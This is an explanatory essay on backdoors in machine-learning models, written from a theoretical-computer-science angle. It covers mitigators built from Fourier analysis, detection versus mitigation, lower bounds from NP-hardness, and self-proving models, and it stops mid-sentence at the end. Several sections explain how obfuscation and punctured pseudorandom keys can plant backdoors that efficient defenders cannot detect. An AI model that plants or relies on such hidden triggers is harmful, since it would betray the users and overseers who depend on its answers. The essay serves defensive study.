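Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. The customer chooses the security parameter *s*, and μ(*s*) shrinks faster than one over any power of *s*.

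The canonical distribution must be fixed before Eve picks *M*, and the same distribution must work for every *M* she could pick. Suppose a canonical function would send a certain taxpayer's filing to audit with probability 4%. The mitigated model then sends the filing to audit with probability within μ(*s*) of 4%, whether Eve puts the taxpayer on her blacklist or her whitelist.

In *Backdoors in ML*, lecture notes from an MIT course, Alam and Saalmann (2026) state the definition using a simulator, a procedure that sees clean data but never sees *M*. The simulator's answer at every input must be statistically close to the mitigator's. Eve therefore gains almost nothing by planting a backdoor, because the customer would have received nearly the same answers from a procedure that never saw her model.

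Goldwasser and colleagues argue that to trust a model made with the help of a suspect one, a customer only has to trust the canonical distribution, which the defender chooses. This distribution could be the output of an honest training run, which is what the customer would have had without outsourcing the work. They compare the argument to the one for differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about people. Someone can safely contribute data to a differentially private survey because the published result would be nearly the same without it.

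Even with the guarantee, the canonical answer can be false at the chosen input. Suppose fraud follows a simple rule except in one filing out of 10,000, and the canonical function follows the rule everywhere. The mitigator then gives the wrong answer on every exceptional filing, however often the IRS runs it. Eve cannot create or move these exceptions, but a tax evader who knows of one can still use it. The evader could also exploit a model that the IRS had honestly trained to follow the rule.

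A mitigator gives a full worst-case guarantee only if its canonical function is the target function. This is true of the self-correctors for polynomials over finite fields, which Alam and Saalmann present as mitigators. Their canonical function is the target polynomial, so the canonical answer is correct on every input.

Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton and two colleagues studied a related game in 2024 with nearly the opposite assumptions. Their attacker chooses both the true function and the backdoored one, but the input is random, and the defender must work out the true answer for that input. In the game studied by Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker chooses the input but not the true labels, which come from nature. This fits the case of a supplier who wants to favour particular taxpayers.

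### Boolean functions as sums of parities

The main global mitigator applies to tasks with yes-or-no answers. Each input is a string of *n* entries, each 1 or −1, and the answer is also 1 or −1. All input strings are equally likely. For any set *S* of positions, the parity χ_S(*x*) is the product of the entries of *x* at those positions. It is 1 if an even number of those entries are −1, and −1 otherwise.

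Every function on these inputs can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of parities. The weights are called Fourier coefficients, and the coefficient of χ_S in *f* is the average of *f*(*x*)χ_S(*x*) over all inputs. For a yes-or-no function, this coefficient is the fraction of inputs on which *f* agrees with χ_S minus the fraction on which it disagrees. The squares of all the coefficients of such a function add up to 1, by Parseval's identity.

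For example, the majority vote of three entries is

maj(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) = ½*x*₁ + ½*x*₂ + ½*x*₃ − ½*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃.

If the entries are 1, 1 and −1, the four terms are ½, ½, −½ and ½, and the sum is 1. Only four of the 2^*n* parities have nonzero coefficients in the majority function, and each coefficient is ½ in absolute value.

A function is τ-heavy if each of its coefficients is either zero or at least τ in absolute value. The three-entry majority is therefore ½-heavy. The degree of a function is the size of the largest set *S* with a nonzero coefficient. Every coefficient of a yes-or-no function of degree *d* is a whole-number multiple of 2^(1−*d*), so the function is 2^(1−*d*)-heavy. Such functions include *d*-juntas, which depend on only *d* of the entries, and decision trees that read at most *d* entries on any input. A heavy function can also have a high degree. For example, the parity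 of all *n* entries has degree *n*, but its only nonzero coefficient is 1.

### Finding the large coefficients and measuring them again

Goldwasser and colleagues give a global mitigator for tasks whose labels are close to a τ-heavy function *h*. It queries the suspect model to find which parities matter, then uses clean examples to determine how much each one matters.

The search uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a tool from cryptography, which finds every large coefficient without examining all 2^*n* of them. In its tree-search form, the algorithm first divides the sets of positions into those that contain position 1 and those that do not. It estimates the sum of squared coefficients in each group and discards any group whose sum is too small to include a large coefficient. It then splits the surviving groups by whether their sets contain position 2, and so on. The squares of all the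 coefficients sum to at most 1, so only about 4/τ² groups can survive any stage if the cutoff is near τ²/4. After *n* stages, each surviving group contains a single set.

To estimate a group's sum after *k* stages, the algorithm forms two queries by combining the same random last *n* − *k* entries with two independent random choices of the first *k* entries. It multiplies the model's two answers by the parities that the group fixes for the first *k* entries, and averages this product over many repetitions. Each query alone is a uniformly random string, as in a random self-reduction.

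Eve can change the coefficients of *M* only slightly. The theorem limits the average squared error of both *M* and *h* against the labels to (τ/6)². By the triangle inequality and Parseval's identity, each coefficient of *M* is then within τ/3 of the corresponding coefficient of *h*. A coefficient that is zero in *h* is therefore at most τ/3 in *M*, while one that is nonzero in *h* is at least 2τ/3 in *M*. The search keeps every set whose coefficient in *M* is at least 2τ/3 and none whose coefficient is below τ/2. Except with negligible probability, it therefore returns exactly the sets with nonzero coefficients in *h*, whichever *M* Eve supplied.

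The mitigator uses *m* clean examples (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) to estimate each listed coefficient as the average of *y*ᵢχ_S(*x*ᵢ). It does not read the sizes of the coefficients from *M*, because Eve could have shifted them a little. The new model *g* is the sum of the listed parities weighted by these estimates, and for yes-or-no labels the answer is the sign of *g*(*x*). The list is almost always the same and the clean examples do not depend on Eve, so *g* has almost the same distribution for every model she could have delivered.

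Suppose the true answer is the majority vote of three unknown entries out of 100, and Eve's model is wrong on 0.1% of inputs, which she chooses. Each wrong answer changes the product *M*(*x*)χ_S(*x*) by 2, so no coefficient can move by more than 0.002. Four coefficients stay at about ½ in absolute value and the rest stay at or below 0.002, so the search finds the four large ones. With 400 clean examples, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the chance that any of the four estimates is off by ¼ or more is at most about 3 in 100,000. If all four are off by less than ¼, *g*(*x*) is less than 1 away from the true answer, so its sign is correct on all 2^100 inputs, including those Eve corrupted.

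The labels in this example follow the rule exactly. When labels only come close to a heavy function, the theorem guarantees a low average error, and for yes-or-no answers the guaranteed error rate ε₁ must be more than four times ε₀. A customer might therefore get a model that is free of Eve's influence but less accurate than the one she delivered.

### What the suspect model contributes

Eve's model contributes only the list of parities, but the list is the hard part to get. A modest number of clean examples is enough to measure the coefficient of a known parity, while finding the right parities among 2^*n* candidates can be very hard from random examples alone. Cryptographers widely believe that identifying an unknown parity from random examples with noisy labels is infeasible, and they base encryption schemes on that belief. The Goldreich–Levin search can easily find the parities with queries,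 even if the model that answers them has a backdoor. An untrusted model can therefore be useful because a customer can query it on any input, which random examples do not allow.

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the saving with functions of degree log *n*, with logarithms to base 2. The standard method for learning such a function from random examples estimates a coefficient for every set of up to log *n* positions, which takes quasi-polynomial time, around *n*^(log *n*). For *n* = 100, there are about 1.27 billion sets of up to six positions, and *n*^(log *n*) is about 2 × 10^13. Doubling *n* to 200 multiplies *n*^(log *n*) by about 20,000, but *n*⁴ by only 16. Computer scientists conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn from random examples even juntas, functions that depend on only a few positions, when that number is log *n*.

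A yes-or-no function of degree log *n* is τ-heavy for τ = 2/*n*, so the mitigator runs in time polynomial in *n* and *s*. For *n* = 100, τ is 0.02 and the list has at most 4/τ² = 10,000 sets.

The number of clean examples is also polynomial, but it can be large. It grows in proportion to 1/(τ²(ε₁ − 4ε₀)), multiplied by *s* plus a logarithmic term. For *n* = 100, the fraction is about 250,000 if the customer accepts a 1% error rate after mitigation. It is several hundred million if that error rate must stay within a few multiples of the rate the theorem allows in the model.

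### How accurate the model must be

A wrong answer of 1 instead of −1 has a squared error of 4, so the limit of (τ/6)² on squared error becomes

ε₀ ≤ (τ/12)²

for the error rate of a yes-or-no model. At degree 3, τ is ¼ and the model may be wrong on at most 1 input in 2,304, or about 0.04%. By the rule of three, about 6,900 test items without an error would confirm this with 95% confidence. Since τ halves with each additional degree, the permitted error rate falls by a factor of four.

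At degree log *n*, the limit is 1/(36*n*²). For *n* = 100 this is 1 in 360,000, and confirming it would take roughly a million test items with no errors. The labels have to meet the same standard, because the theorem also requires them to disagree with the heavy function on at most a fraction ε₀ of inputs. Eve's fraud model, at 90% accuracy, is far from meeting either limit.

The requirement is strictest where the mitigator is most useful. When the degree is 3 and *n* = 100, there are only 166,751 sets of up to three positions, so the customer could estimate every coefficient from clean examples and would not need the supplier.

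The theorem is stricter than it needs to be for yes-or-no answers, however. If *M* and *h* each disagree with the labels on at most a fraction ε of inputs, they disagree with each other on at most 2ε. By the calculation in the majority example, no coefficient can then differ by more than 4ε. The list is safe as long as 4ε is at most τ/3, which gives

ε ≤ τ/12

without the square. The permitted error rate becomes 2.1% at degree 3 and 0.17% at degree log *n* with *n* = 100, and in the second case 1,800 error-free test items would be enough. The rest of the mitigator's proof goes through unchanged, although the labels must meet the new limit too.

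For models that output real numbers, the method cannot tolerate a squared error as large as τ². Goldwasser and colleagues consider a target with two coefficients of exactly τ. A supplier can delete either one, which adds τ² to the average squared error, and the search will miss the deleted coefficient. The choice of which to delete determines which of two repaired models results, so the answers depend on the supplier. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct local mitigators for linear and polynomial functions of real numbers, using a different method that must account for the loss of precision.

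### Is mitigation really easier than detection?

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares detection and mitigation in a different setting, where the defender trains the model honestly and the attacker only supplies inputs. The defender publishes a model *f* with a low error rate, the attacker studies it and sends an input *x*, and the defender responds. A defence by detection must raise a flag whenever *f*(*x*) is wrong. A defence by mitigation may compute a new answer *y*, and must raise a flag only when *y* is wrong. Both kinds of defence may fail with a small probability, and both must leave ordinary inputs unflagged with high probability.

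For classification, where each input has one correct answer, Gluch and Goldwasser prove that a task has a defence by detection exactly when it has a defence by mitigation. A detector becomes a mitigator if it returns the model's answer *f*(*x*) along with its flag. To turn a mitigator into a detector, the defender runs the mitigator to get an answer *y*, then raises a flag if the mitigator does so or if *y* differs from *f*(*x*). If *f*(*x*) is wrong and *y* is right, the two differ, so the defender raises a flag.

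Gluch and Goldwasser explain that this result is compatible with the claim that a customer can remove undetectable backdoors, though the two seem to conflict. Their equivalence assumes an honest trainer, and it is not clear that it holds for a malicious one. "Detect" can also mean either finding a wrong answer or finding that someone planted it. The IRS could compare Eve's answer with the mitigator's and would often discover that her model was wrong about a particular filing. It would not learn whether she had planted the error, because an honestly trained model with the same score is also wrong somewhere. It also would not learn which other filings her model gets wrong without trying them.

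The equivalence between detection and mitigation fails for generative tasks, where an input can have many correct answers. Two good models often give different correct answers to the same prompt, so a disagreement no longer indicates an error. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not, assuming certain advanced cryptographic tools exist.

Each question in this task has a level of difficulty, and a correct answer to a question of level *k* is itself a question of level at least *k* + √*k* (rounded down). Training a model to answer questions up to level *k* takes a number of examples proportional to *k*. If the trainer used *K* examples, an attacker can start with an easy question and keep giving the model's answer back to it as the next question. After about √*K* rounds, the attacker has a question that is too hard for the model.

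Half of the questions in the task are encrypted to hide their level, so the attacker can make the hard question look like any other, and a detector cannot flag it without also flagging ordinary questions. But the question is only slightly too hard, because the model produced it, and a mitigator that collects about √*K* fresh examples after training can answer it. Detection remains impossible even if the detector can use a number of examples polynomial in *K* and the attacker only a constant number.

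A later version of the paper measures each side's resources by the size of the circuits it can run. It shows that if one side has quadratically more resources than the other, every learnable classification task has either a defence or a transferable attack, which produces natural-looking inputs that fool every defender below a given size. The proof treats the contest as a game in which the side with the better strategy can approximate that strategy with a random mixture of a few small circuits. The proof again depends on each input having a single correct answer.

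For generative tasks, the later version constructs an example in which, with somewhat less than a quadratic advantage, neither a transferable attack nor a fixed defence exists. A defender can still succeed by waiting for the input and then using about the square root of the training budget on it. This defender answers by a separate computation whose result can be certified, without consulting the published model. The mitigators of Goldwasser and colleagues, by contrast, are fast because they query the supplied model. The later version leaves open whether there is a task in which a robust answer requires reusing the trained model.

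## The case that most tasks have no such reduction

Every corrector and mitigator described so far depends on a known rule that relates the true answer on one input to the true answers on others. Sceptics point to theorems about cases where the defender has no such rule, or knows too little about where the inputs come from.

### Tasks without any pattern

Suppose a separate coin toss fixes the true answer, 0 or 1, for each string of *n* bits. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a global mitigator in the easiest case, where the suspect model is honest and always right. The mitigator draws *k* clean labelled examples and makes *q* queries, with *k* and *q* each at most a quarter of the number of possible inputs. A learner without access to the model can match the mitigator's accuracy with about 2(*k* + *q*) random examples.

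In the proof, the mitigator can do no better than keep a table of the answers it has seen and guess everywhere else. A learner can fill a table of the same size from random examples, and it needs more examples only because some repeat. For instance, there are 1,048,576 possible 20-bit inputs. A mitigator that uses 100,000 examples and 100,000 queries has at most 200,000 entries in its table, and a learner needs about 222,000 random examples to collect as many. Both end up wrong on about 40% of all inputs.

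A local mitigator is no better off, because the only reply that bears on its input is the one Eve may have corrupted.

Nearly all functions are like this, in the sense that only a tiny fraction of the 2^(2^*n*) possible yes-or-no functions of *n*-bit inputs have a description much shorter than the full table. But nobody can train a model to do well on such a function either, because the training examples carry no information about other inputs. If a model scores well on new examples, its task must have some structure, but that structure may be too loose for a random self-reduction. For example, similar photographs usually show the same object, but a recovery function has to give the exact answer for every input and every choice of random numbers.

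### Arbitrary input distributions

Structure in the labels is not always enough. In *On The Power of Membership Queries in Agnostic Learning*, Feldman (2009) studied agnostic learners, which must cope with any labels and find a function whose error rate is within ε of the lowest in a chosen class. Some learners see only random labelled examples, while others can also query the labelling function at inputs of their choice. Feldman proved that if a learner with queries succeeds for every input distribution, a learner without queries can do nearly as well, as Kearns, Schapire and Sellie had conjectured in 1994.

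The learner without queries simulates the other one:

1. It draws a sample large enough that every function under consideration has nearly the same error rate on the sample as on the whole distribution.
2. It cancels pairs of examples that give one input opposite labels, since every function is wrong on exactly one example in each pair.
3. It runs the query algorithm as if the remaining sample were the entire input distribution. When the algorithm queries an input in the sample, it gets the sample's label. For any other input, it gets the answer 1.

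The invented answers do no harm, because the algorithm only has to do well on inputs in the sample. The function it finds is nearly the best on the sample, and therefore on the original distribution. Apart from logarithmic factors, the sample size is proportional to *d*/ε². Here *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which a class of functions can produce every possible pattern of answers.

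Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to mitigation. If the suspect model is correct, querying it is the same as querying the labelling function. A black-box mitigator that worked for every input distribution could therefore use at most slightly fewer resources than training from random examples, so the customer might as well discard the model.

The simulation fails for algorithms that require uniform inputs. A sample of a million 100-bit strings contains less than one in 10^24 of all such strings, so such an algorithm has no guarantee when its inputs come only from that sample. Feldman also proved that, if one-way functions exist, queries can help a great deal with uniform inputs. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography assumes they exist.

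The proof uses inputs with two parts, *z* and *x*. The label is *F*(*z*) times a parity of *x*, where *F* is a function with values 1 and −1 that looks random to anyone without its secret key. Random examples almost never repeat a value of *z*, so their labels look random and hide the parity. A learner that can make queries can keep *z* fixed and vary *x*, so *F*(*z*) stays constant and the Goldreich–Levin search finds the parity. Feldman also divides the inputs into many blocks and uses the parity in each block to encode the keys for earlier blocks, so that the learner can predict new labels as well.

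The mitigators in the previous section rely on this exception for uniform inputs. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (Lange and Qiao, 2025) shows that the exception depends heavily on assuming the inputs are uniform. The result concerns a learner that may reject the input distribution, but not if the inputs are uniform. Any function it outputs must be nearly the best for whatever distribution the examples came from. If such a learner succeeds in time *t* with queries, then some learner succeeds over uniform inputs in time polynomial in *t* from random examples alone.

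In the simplest version of the proof, a tester has examples with uniform inputs and must decide whether the labels follow a function in the class or are coin tosses. The tester invents a random function, uses it to answer the learner's queries, and passes on only the examples whose labels agree with it. If the labels are coin tosses, the surviving inputs are still uniform, so the learner must output a function, which will be wrong on about half of any fresh examples. If the labels follow a function in the class, the learner must either reject or output an accurate function, and either outcome shows that the labels are not coin tosses. By an earlier theorem, an efficient test of this kind yields an efficient learner from random examples.

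Checking the distribution can make learning take far longer. A learner with queries that can assume the inputs are uniform can learn a function that depends on *k* unknown positions out of *n* in time 2^*O*(*k*) times a polynomial in *n*. If it also has to check the distribution, it needs time *n*^Ω(*k*), assuming that sparse parities are as hard to learn from noisy examples as cryptographers believe. With *n* = 100 and *k* = 10, and ignoring constants in the exponents, 2^*k* is about a thousand and *n*^*k* is 10^20. Lange and Qiao also show, without any unproven assumption, that a large family of query algorithms cannot check the distribution and remain efficient. The family includes a well-known algorithm for learning decision trees built on the Goldreich–Levin search.

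This is a serious limitation for the IRS, whose filings come from the population. It matters much less for multiplication modulo a prime, because the evaluator generates the test inputs and knows they are uniform.

### Networks that imitate random functions

Feldman's function *F* belongs to a pseudorandom function family, which has one function for each secret key. Each function is quick to compute with its key, but no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish it from a truly random function by querying it. Cryptographers can build such a family from any one-way function. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and Hirahara and Nanashima, in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, call it a long-standing open question whether they must exist if some NP problems are hard on average.

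A neural network of moderate size can compute a pseudorandom function, because its units can imitate the logic gates of any circuit, so no efficient random self-reduction works for every function that such networks can compute. If one did, anyone could use it to tell whether an unknown function *f* with one-bit answers is pseudorandom or truly random. They would choose *x* and *r*, query *f* at *x* and at *u*₁, …, *u*ₖ, and check whether the recovery function returns *f*(*x*). A pseudorandom function would pass every time. For a truly random function, *f*(*x*) is a random bit independent of the other replies, unless *x* is one of the *u*ᵢ. Each *u*ᵢ is uniformly distributed, so that happens with probability at most *k*/2^*n*, and a random function would fail about half of the checks. Twenty checks would separate the two almost perfectly, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom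 function.

A defender who knows only that some network can do the task therefore has no reduction to use. This limit doesn't apply to a defender who knows more about the task, for example that it is evaluating a polynomial of degree 8.

### When seeing the weights helps

A defender who can read the weights has more to work with than replies to queries. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this case as a game:

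1. The attacker chooses an input distribution and an honest function *f* from a known class.
2. Chance draws an input *x*\* from the distribution, which becomes the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class that gives the wrong answer at *x*\* but differs from *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a fresh random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and must say which. The defender sees the function's full description.

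If the defender has unlimited computation, its chance of losing is proportional to *d*ε, up to a maximum of one half, where *d* is the VC dimension of the class. The defence trains new models on random inputs labelled by the suspect function. Each training set has about 1/(5ε) examples, so it has at most about a one in five chance of including an input where *f* and *f*\* differ. If most of the new models disagree with the suspect function at the given input, the defender concludes that the input is a trigger. The same method runs in polynomial time whenever the class is efficiently learnable from random examples and ε is small enough.

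For some classes, reading the model is much faster than learning it. A decision tree examines one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf containing the answer. If the honest tree and the backdoored tree reach leaves at depths *a* and *b* on the trigger, they examine at most *a* + *b* bits between them. Every input that matches the trigger on those bits gets the same two conflicting answers, so the trees differ on at least a fraction 2^−(*a*+*b*) of uniform inputs. If they differ on at most one input in 10^12, then *a* + *b* is at least 40, so at least one of the two leaves is at depth 20 or more. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf that deep with probability at most 1,000/2^20, or about 0.1%. The defender can therefore flag any input that does so, without running the tree on any other input.

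Similar checks can fail for other kinds of functions. Christiano and colleagues describe an example by Thomas Read of two logical formulas that differ only on a single input, which triggers a backdoor in one of them. On random inputs, every gate in the backdoored formula receives each possible combination of signals at least one time in eight, so the trigger doesn't produce an unusual combination at any gate.

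If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscators both exist, there is no efficient defence for polynomial-size circuits in general. An indistinguishability obfuscator scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with identical behaviour the scrambled version came from. In 2021, cryptographers constructed one whose security relies on well-studied assumptions.

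The attacker's honest model is an obfuscated program for a pseudorandom function. After the trigger is drawn at random, the attacker makes a "punctured" key, which computes the function everywhere except at the trigger and gives no usable information about its value there. The backdoored model is an obfuscated program that contains this key and the wrong answer for the trigger.

A third program, containing the punctured key and the right answer for the trigger, shows why an efficient defender cannot distinguish the two models. This program behaves exactly like the honest model, so the obfuscator makes them indistinguishable. It is also indistinguishable from the backdoored model, because someone who has only the punctured key cannot tell the right answer from a coin toss. An efficient defender therefore has at most a negligible advantage over guessing when trying to distinguish the honest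 and backdoored models, which differ on just one input out of 2^*n*. A defender with unlimited computing time would almost always win, because the VC dimension of these circuits is only polynomial in *n*.

The same construction defeats mitigators that read the weights. A secure and accurate mitigator would return the honest answer at nearly every randomly drawn trigger, whichever model it received. The defender could then compare this answer with the suspect model's and win the game. Clean examples would not help, because the backdoored model already gives the right answer everywhere except at the trigger.

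Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network obfuscated in this way. They consider a looser kind of obfuscation much more plausible, since trained networks are already hard to reverse-engineer. A defender who can inspect the training process might do better. Anyone with the original key could easily detect the trigger in their construction.

The game reverses who chooses the input and who chooses the true labels. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that it also gives the defender only examples labelled by the suspect model. In addition, the defender must determine the honest function's answer exactly, while a mitigator only has to give a canonical answer.

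This last difference can decide who wins. Suppose each function answers yes on exactly one input, and the attacker could see the trigger before choosing *f*. The attacker could then let *f* answer yes at the trigger and *f*\* at some other random input. In both cases the defender would see a function that answers yes at one random input, along with an unrelated input, and could only guess which case it faced. A mitigator, however, could answer no everywhere. It would be wrong on one input, but its answers would be the same whatever model the supplier delivered.

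### Problems as hard as any in NP

The results so far concern whole classes of functions and leave open whether a particular important problem has a reduction. There is strong evidence that NP-complete problems do not have one.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every yes has a short certificate that can be checked quickly. One example is whether a set of jobs can all finish by Friday, because a timetable proves a yes. No comparable certificate is known for a no. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, since a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

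The polynomial hierarchy extends NP by alternating "there is" and "for every". "Is there a timetable that meets the deadline?" is a question on the first level. "Is there a timetable that meets the deadline for every possible combination of delays?" is on the second, and each further alternation adds a level. Complexity theorists expect every level to contain problems that are not on the levels below. Hardly anyone believes that the hierarchy collapses to the third level, which would mean that every question on a higher level could be restated as one on the third.

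Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved in 1993 that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level if an NP-complete problem had a non-adaptive random self-reduction, meaning one that fixes all its queries before receiving any answers. *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2005) explains the proof, which uses the reduction to certify that the correct answer for an input is "no".

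Suppose a powerful but untrustworthy prover wants to convince a verifier that the answer at *x* is no. The verifier runs the query functions many times with fresh random numbers and sends all the queries to the prover, who must attach a certificate to every yes. The certificates prevent false yes answers, but the prover could still answer no when the correct answer is yes. Each query, taken alone, is a uniformly random instance of the problem, so the expected share of yes answers depends only on the length of the input. The verifier knows this share in advance and rejects if there are clearly too few yes answers, which limits how many false no answers the prover can give.

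With 10 queries per run and 10,000 runs, the number of yes answers will usually be within 1,000 of its expected value. The prover can then hide at most about 2,000 of them without being caught. Those lies spoil at most about 2,000 runs, and the other 8,000 or so give the right answer at *x*. A no answer would therefore have a short interactive proof, and if this held for an NP-complete problem, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

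Bogdanov and Trevisan removed the condition that each query must be distributed like a test input. Their theorem covers every non-adaptive self-corrector that works for all programs with an error rate below one over some polynomial in *n*, measured on any distribution that an efficient algorithm can sample from. They call a query "heavy" if the corrector makes it much more often than uniform sampling would. They can set the threshold so that the fraction of inputs that are heavy is at most the error rate the corrector tolerates. A program could be wrong on all of them and still be accurate enough, so the corrector has to work even if the program answers no to each one. The remaining queries are spread out enough for a more elaborate version of the interactive proof.

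The theorem does not cover adaptive correctors, but they are no more promising for some NP-complete problems. Nareddy and Mishra mention the problem of deciding whether a network of *n* points contains a clique of *n*/2 points. A random network almost never does (for *n* = 100, the probability is below 10^−300), so a program that always prints "no" has a nearly perfect average score on uniformly random networks, but that score gives no information about the hard instances. Any efficient corrector for this problem, adaptive or not, could use that program to solve every instance, and hence every problem in NP.

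### What remains possible

Adaptive reductions do exist for some problems. Bogdanov and Trevisan point out that the best-known reductions for lattice problems, which underlie much of post-quantum cryptography, are adaptive. However, the worst-case problems these reductions solve are approximate, and they are unlikely to be NP-complete because both their yes and no answers have short certificates.

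A reduction could also use the program's code, because the theorem covers only procedures with black-box access. In their survey of average-case complexity, Bogdanov and Trevisan cite some progress by Gutfreund and Ta-Shma on such reductions. For a machine-learning model, the code includes the weights, and obfuscation may be an obstacle.

The most productive response has been to work on problems with suitable algebraic structure. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) lists the permanent, the discrete logarithm, quadratic residuosity (the question behind Goldwasser and Micali's encryption) and certain lattice problems as having known worst-case to average-case reductions. But it describes black-box reductions for NP-complete problems as unlikely. The permanent is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, so difficulty alone doesn't rule out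 a reduction. The interactive proof described above needs a short certificate for every yes answer, and no such certificates are known for questions about the value of a permanent.

In 2021, Shuichi Hirahara proved that if every problem in the polynomial hierarchy is easy on average, then every problem in it can be solved on all inputs in time 2^*O*(*n*/log *n*). For *n* = 1,000, ignoring the constant, this is about 2^100 steps, compared with 2^1000 to try every string of that length. The result doesn't provide a self-corrector for an individual program, because it assumes good average-case algorithms for the entire hierarchy.

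In *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) proved that Hirahara's bound can be replaced with polynomial time if and only if an efficient algorithm for a coarse version of a compression task would yield one for a finer version. The task is to estimate the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit *t*. In the coarse version, the algorithm must recognise strings that have no short program even when the time limit grows to a polynomial in *t*. In the finer version, the limit grows only to *t* plus a polynomial in the length of the string.

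Goldberg and colleagues proved a similar implication for algorithms that only have to work on average, but not for algorithms that must work on every input. They also constructed a hypothetical setting in which all programs can consult the same outside source of answers, and there the coarse version is easy and the finer one is hard. A proof of the implication for every input must therefore use methods that would fail in that setting, which excludes many of the standard techniques of complexity theory.

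## The case for other guarantees: proofs with each answer and estimates of rare failure

A customer who cannot correct a model's answer may still be able to check it, because some answers are much easier to check than to find. A customer who checks every answer does not need to know how often the model is right. When no such check exists, some researchers accept that a model will occasionally fail and try to estimate how often, or to limit the damage.

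### Answers that come with a proof

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, propose training a model to prove each of its answers to a verifier. They published the work at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*. The verifier is an efficient program that people write by hand for one target function *f*. It receives an input *x* and a claimed answer *y*, exchanges messages with the model, and then accepts or rejects. Its designers must prove two properties:

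- **Completeness:** there is an honest prover that can always get the right answer accepted, for every *x*.
- **Soundness:** if *y* ≠ *f*(*x*), the verifier accepts with probability at most δ, whatever the prover does.

Soundness covers every input and every prover, even one with unlimited computing power and access to the verifier's code. But the prover must not have access to the verifier's random choices in advance. The verifier must also do less work than the honest prover, for the same reason that Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld limited their correctors.

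Amit and colleagues use the greatest common divisor as their example. Suppose a model outputs 53 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159. Its proof is the pair 1 and −1, because 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53. The verifier checks that this equation holds and that 53 divides both 212 and 159, which takes two multiplications, an addition and two divisions.

No proof can make this verifier accept a wrong answer, so the soundness error δ is zero. An accepted answer is a sum of multiples of the two inputs, so the true greatest common divisor divides it. The accepted answer also divides both inputs, so it can't exceed the greatest common divisor and must equal it. If the model claimed that the answer for 212 and 159 was 1, the division check would succeed, but the sum check would fail because every sum of their multiples is a multiple of 53.

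Completeness and soundness are worst-case guarantees about the verifier, but the model's success is still measured as an average. Amit and colleagues define a model's verifiability as the probability that the verifier accepts its answer when *x* is drawn from a given distribution. A model with verifiability β has an average-case accuracy of at least β − δ, because the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most δ. For a particular *x*, the model may fail to prove its answer even when the answer is right, but the user sees immediately that the proof failed and can discard the answer.

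### Training a model to prove

Amit and colleagues give two training methods. One, Transcript Learning, uses records of conversations in which an honest prover convinced the verifier. It trains the model, one token (a small unit of text) at a time, to be more likely to produce the honest prover's answer and messages. A model that reproduces an accepted conversation will also be accepted, so the probability of an exact match is a lower bound on verifiability.

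The method provably reaches a verifiability of 1 − ε, on average, with a number of examples proportional to *C*²/ε², where *C* is the maximum number of tokens the prover sends. Halving ε or doubling the maximum proof length therefore quadruples the number of examples. This result assumes that the training objective is concave, meaning roughly that it has a single peak, which is not true of neural networks in general.

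The records can come from running an honest prover, if an efficient one exists. Otherwise, one may be able to work backwards from a proof to a question. For example, factoring *p* − 1 is hard for a given large prime *p*, but it is easy to choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. The resulting questions must be distributed like the ones users will ask. Amit and colleagues warn that a model may otherwise learn patterns in how the questions were generated.

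The other method, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, needs no honest prover. The model produces its own answers and proofs, and training reinforces the ones the verifier accepts. The model can't learn this way if the verifier never accepts its proofs, so Amit and colleagues train it with Transcript Learning first.

They tested both methods on the greatest common divisor, with a transformer of 6.3 million parameters trained from scratch. The inputs were pairs of whole numbers up to 10,000, with small numbers more likely than large ones. The table gives the results on 1,000 pairs held back from training.

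| Training | Right answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not applicable |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with worked steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain Transcript Learning, the model gave a right answer without a valid proof for more than a third of the pairs. Verifier feedback about halved that share, but the run took more than a month on one graphics processor. Adding worked steps from the Euclidean algorithm, the standard method for this problem, was much more effective and took far less time. When training showed at most *T* steps, the model could also prove answers for some pairs that need more than *T*, so it wasn't only copying the steps it had seen.

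This is a small test on a problem that ordinary software solves instantly. Verifier feedback has since spread to large language models, where a closely related method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Amit and colleagues describe it as their method with an added penalty for moving too far from the starting model. A user benefits from the proof guarantee only if the check is also available after training. A training program that only compares answers with a stored key cannot check the answer to a new question.

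### A refusal or an answer

Matrix multiplication has both a fast check and a random self-reduction, so we can compare them directly. Suppose a program multiplies 1,000 × 1,000 matrices of remainders modulo 101, and an adversary has chosen 5% of the possible pairs for it to get wrong.

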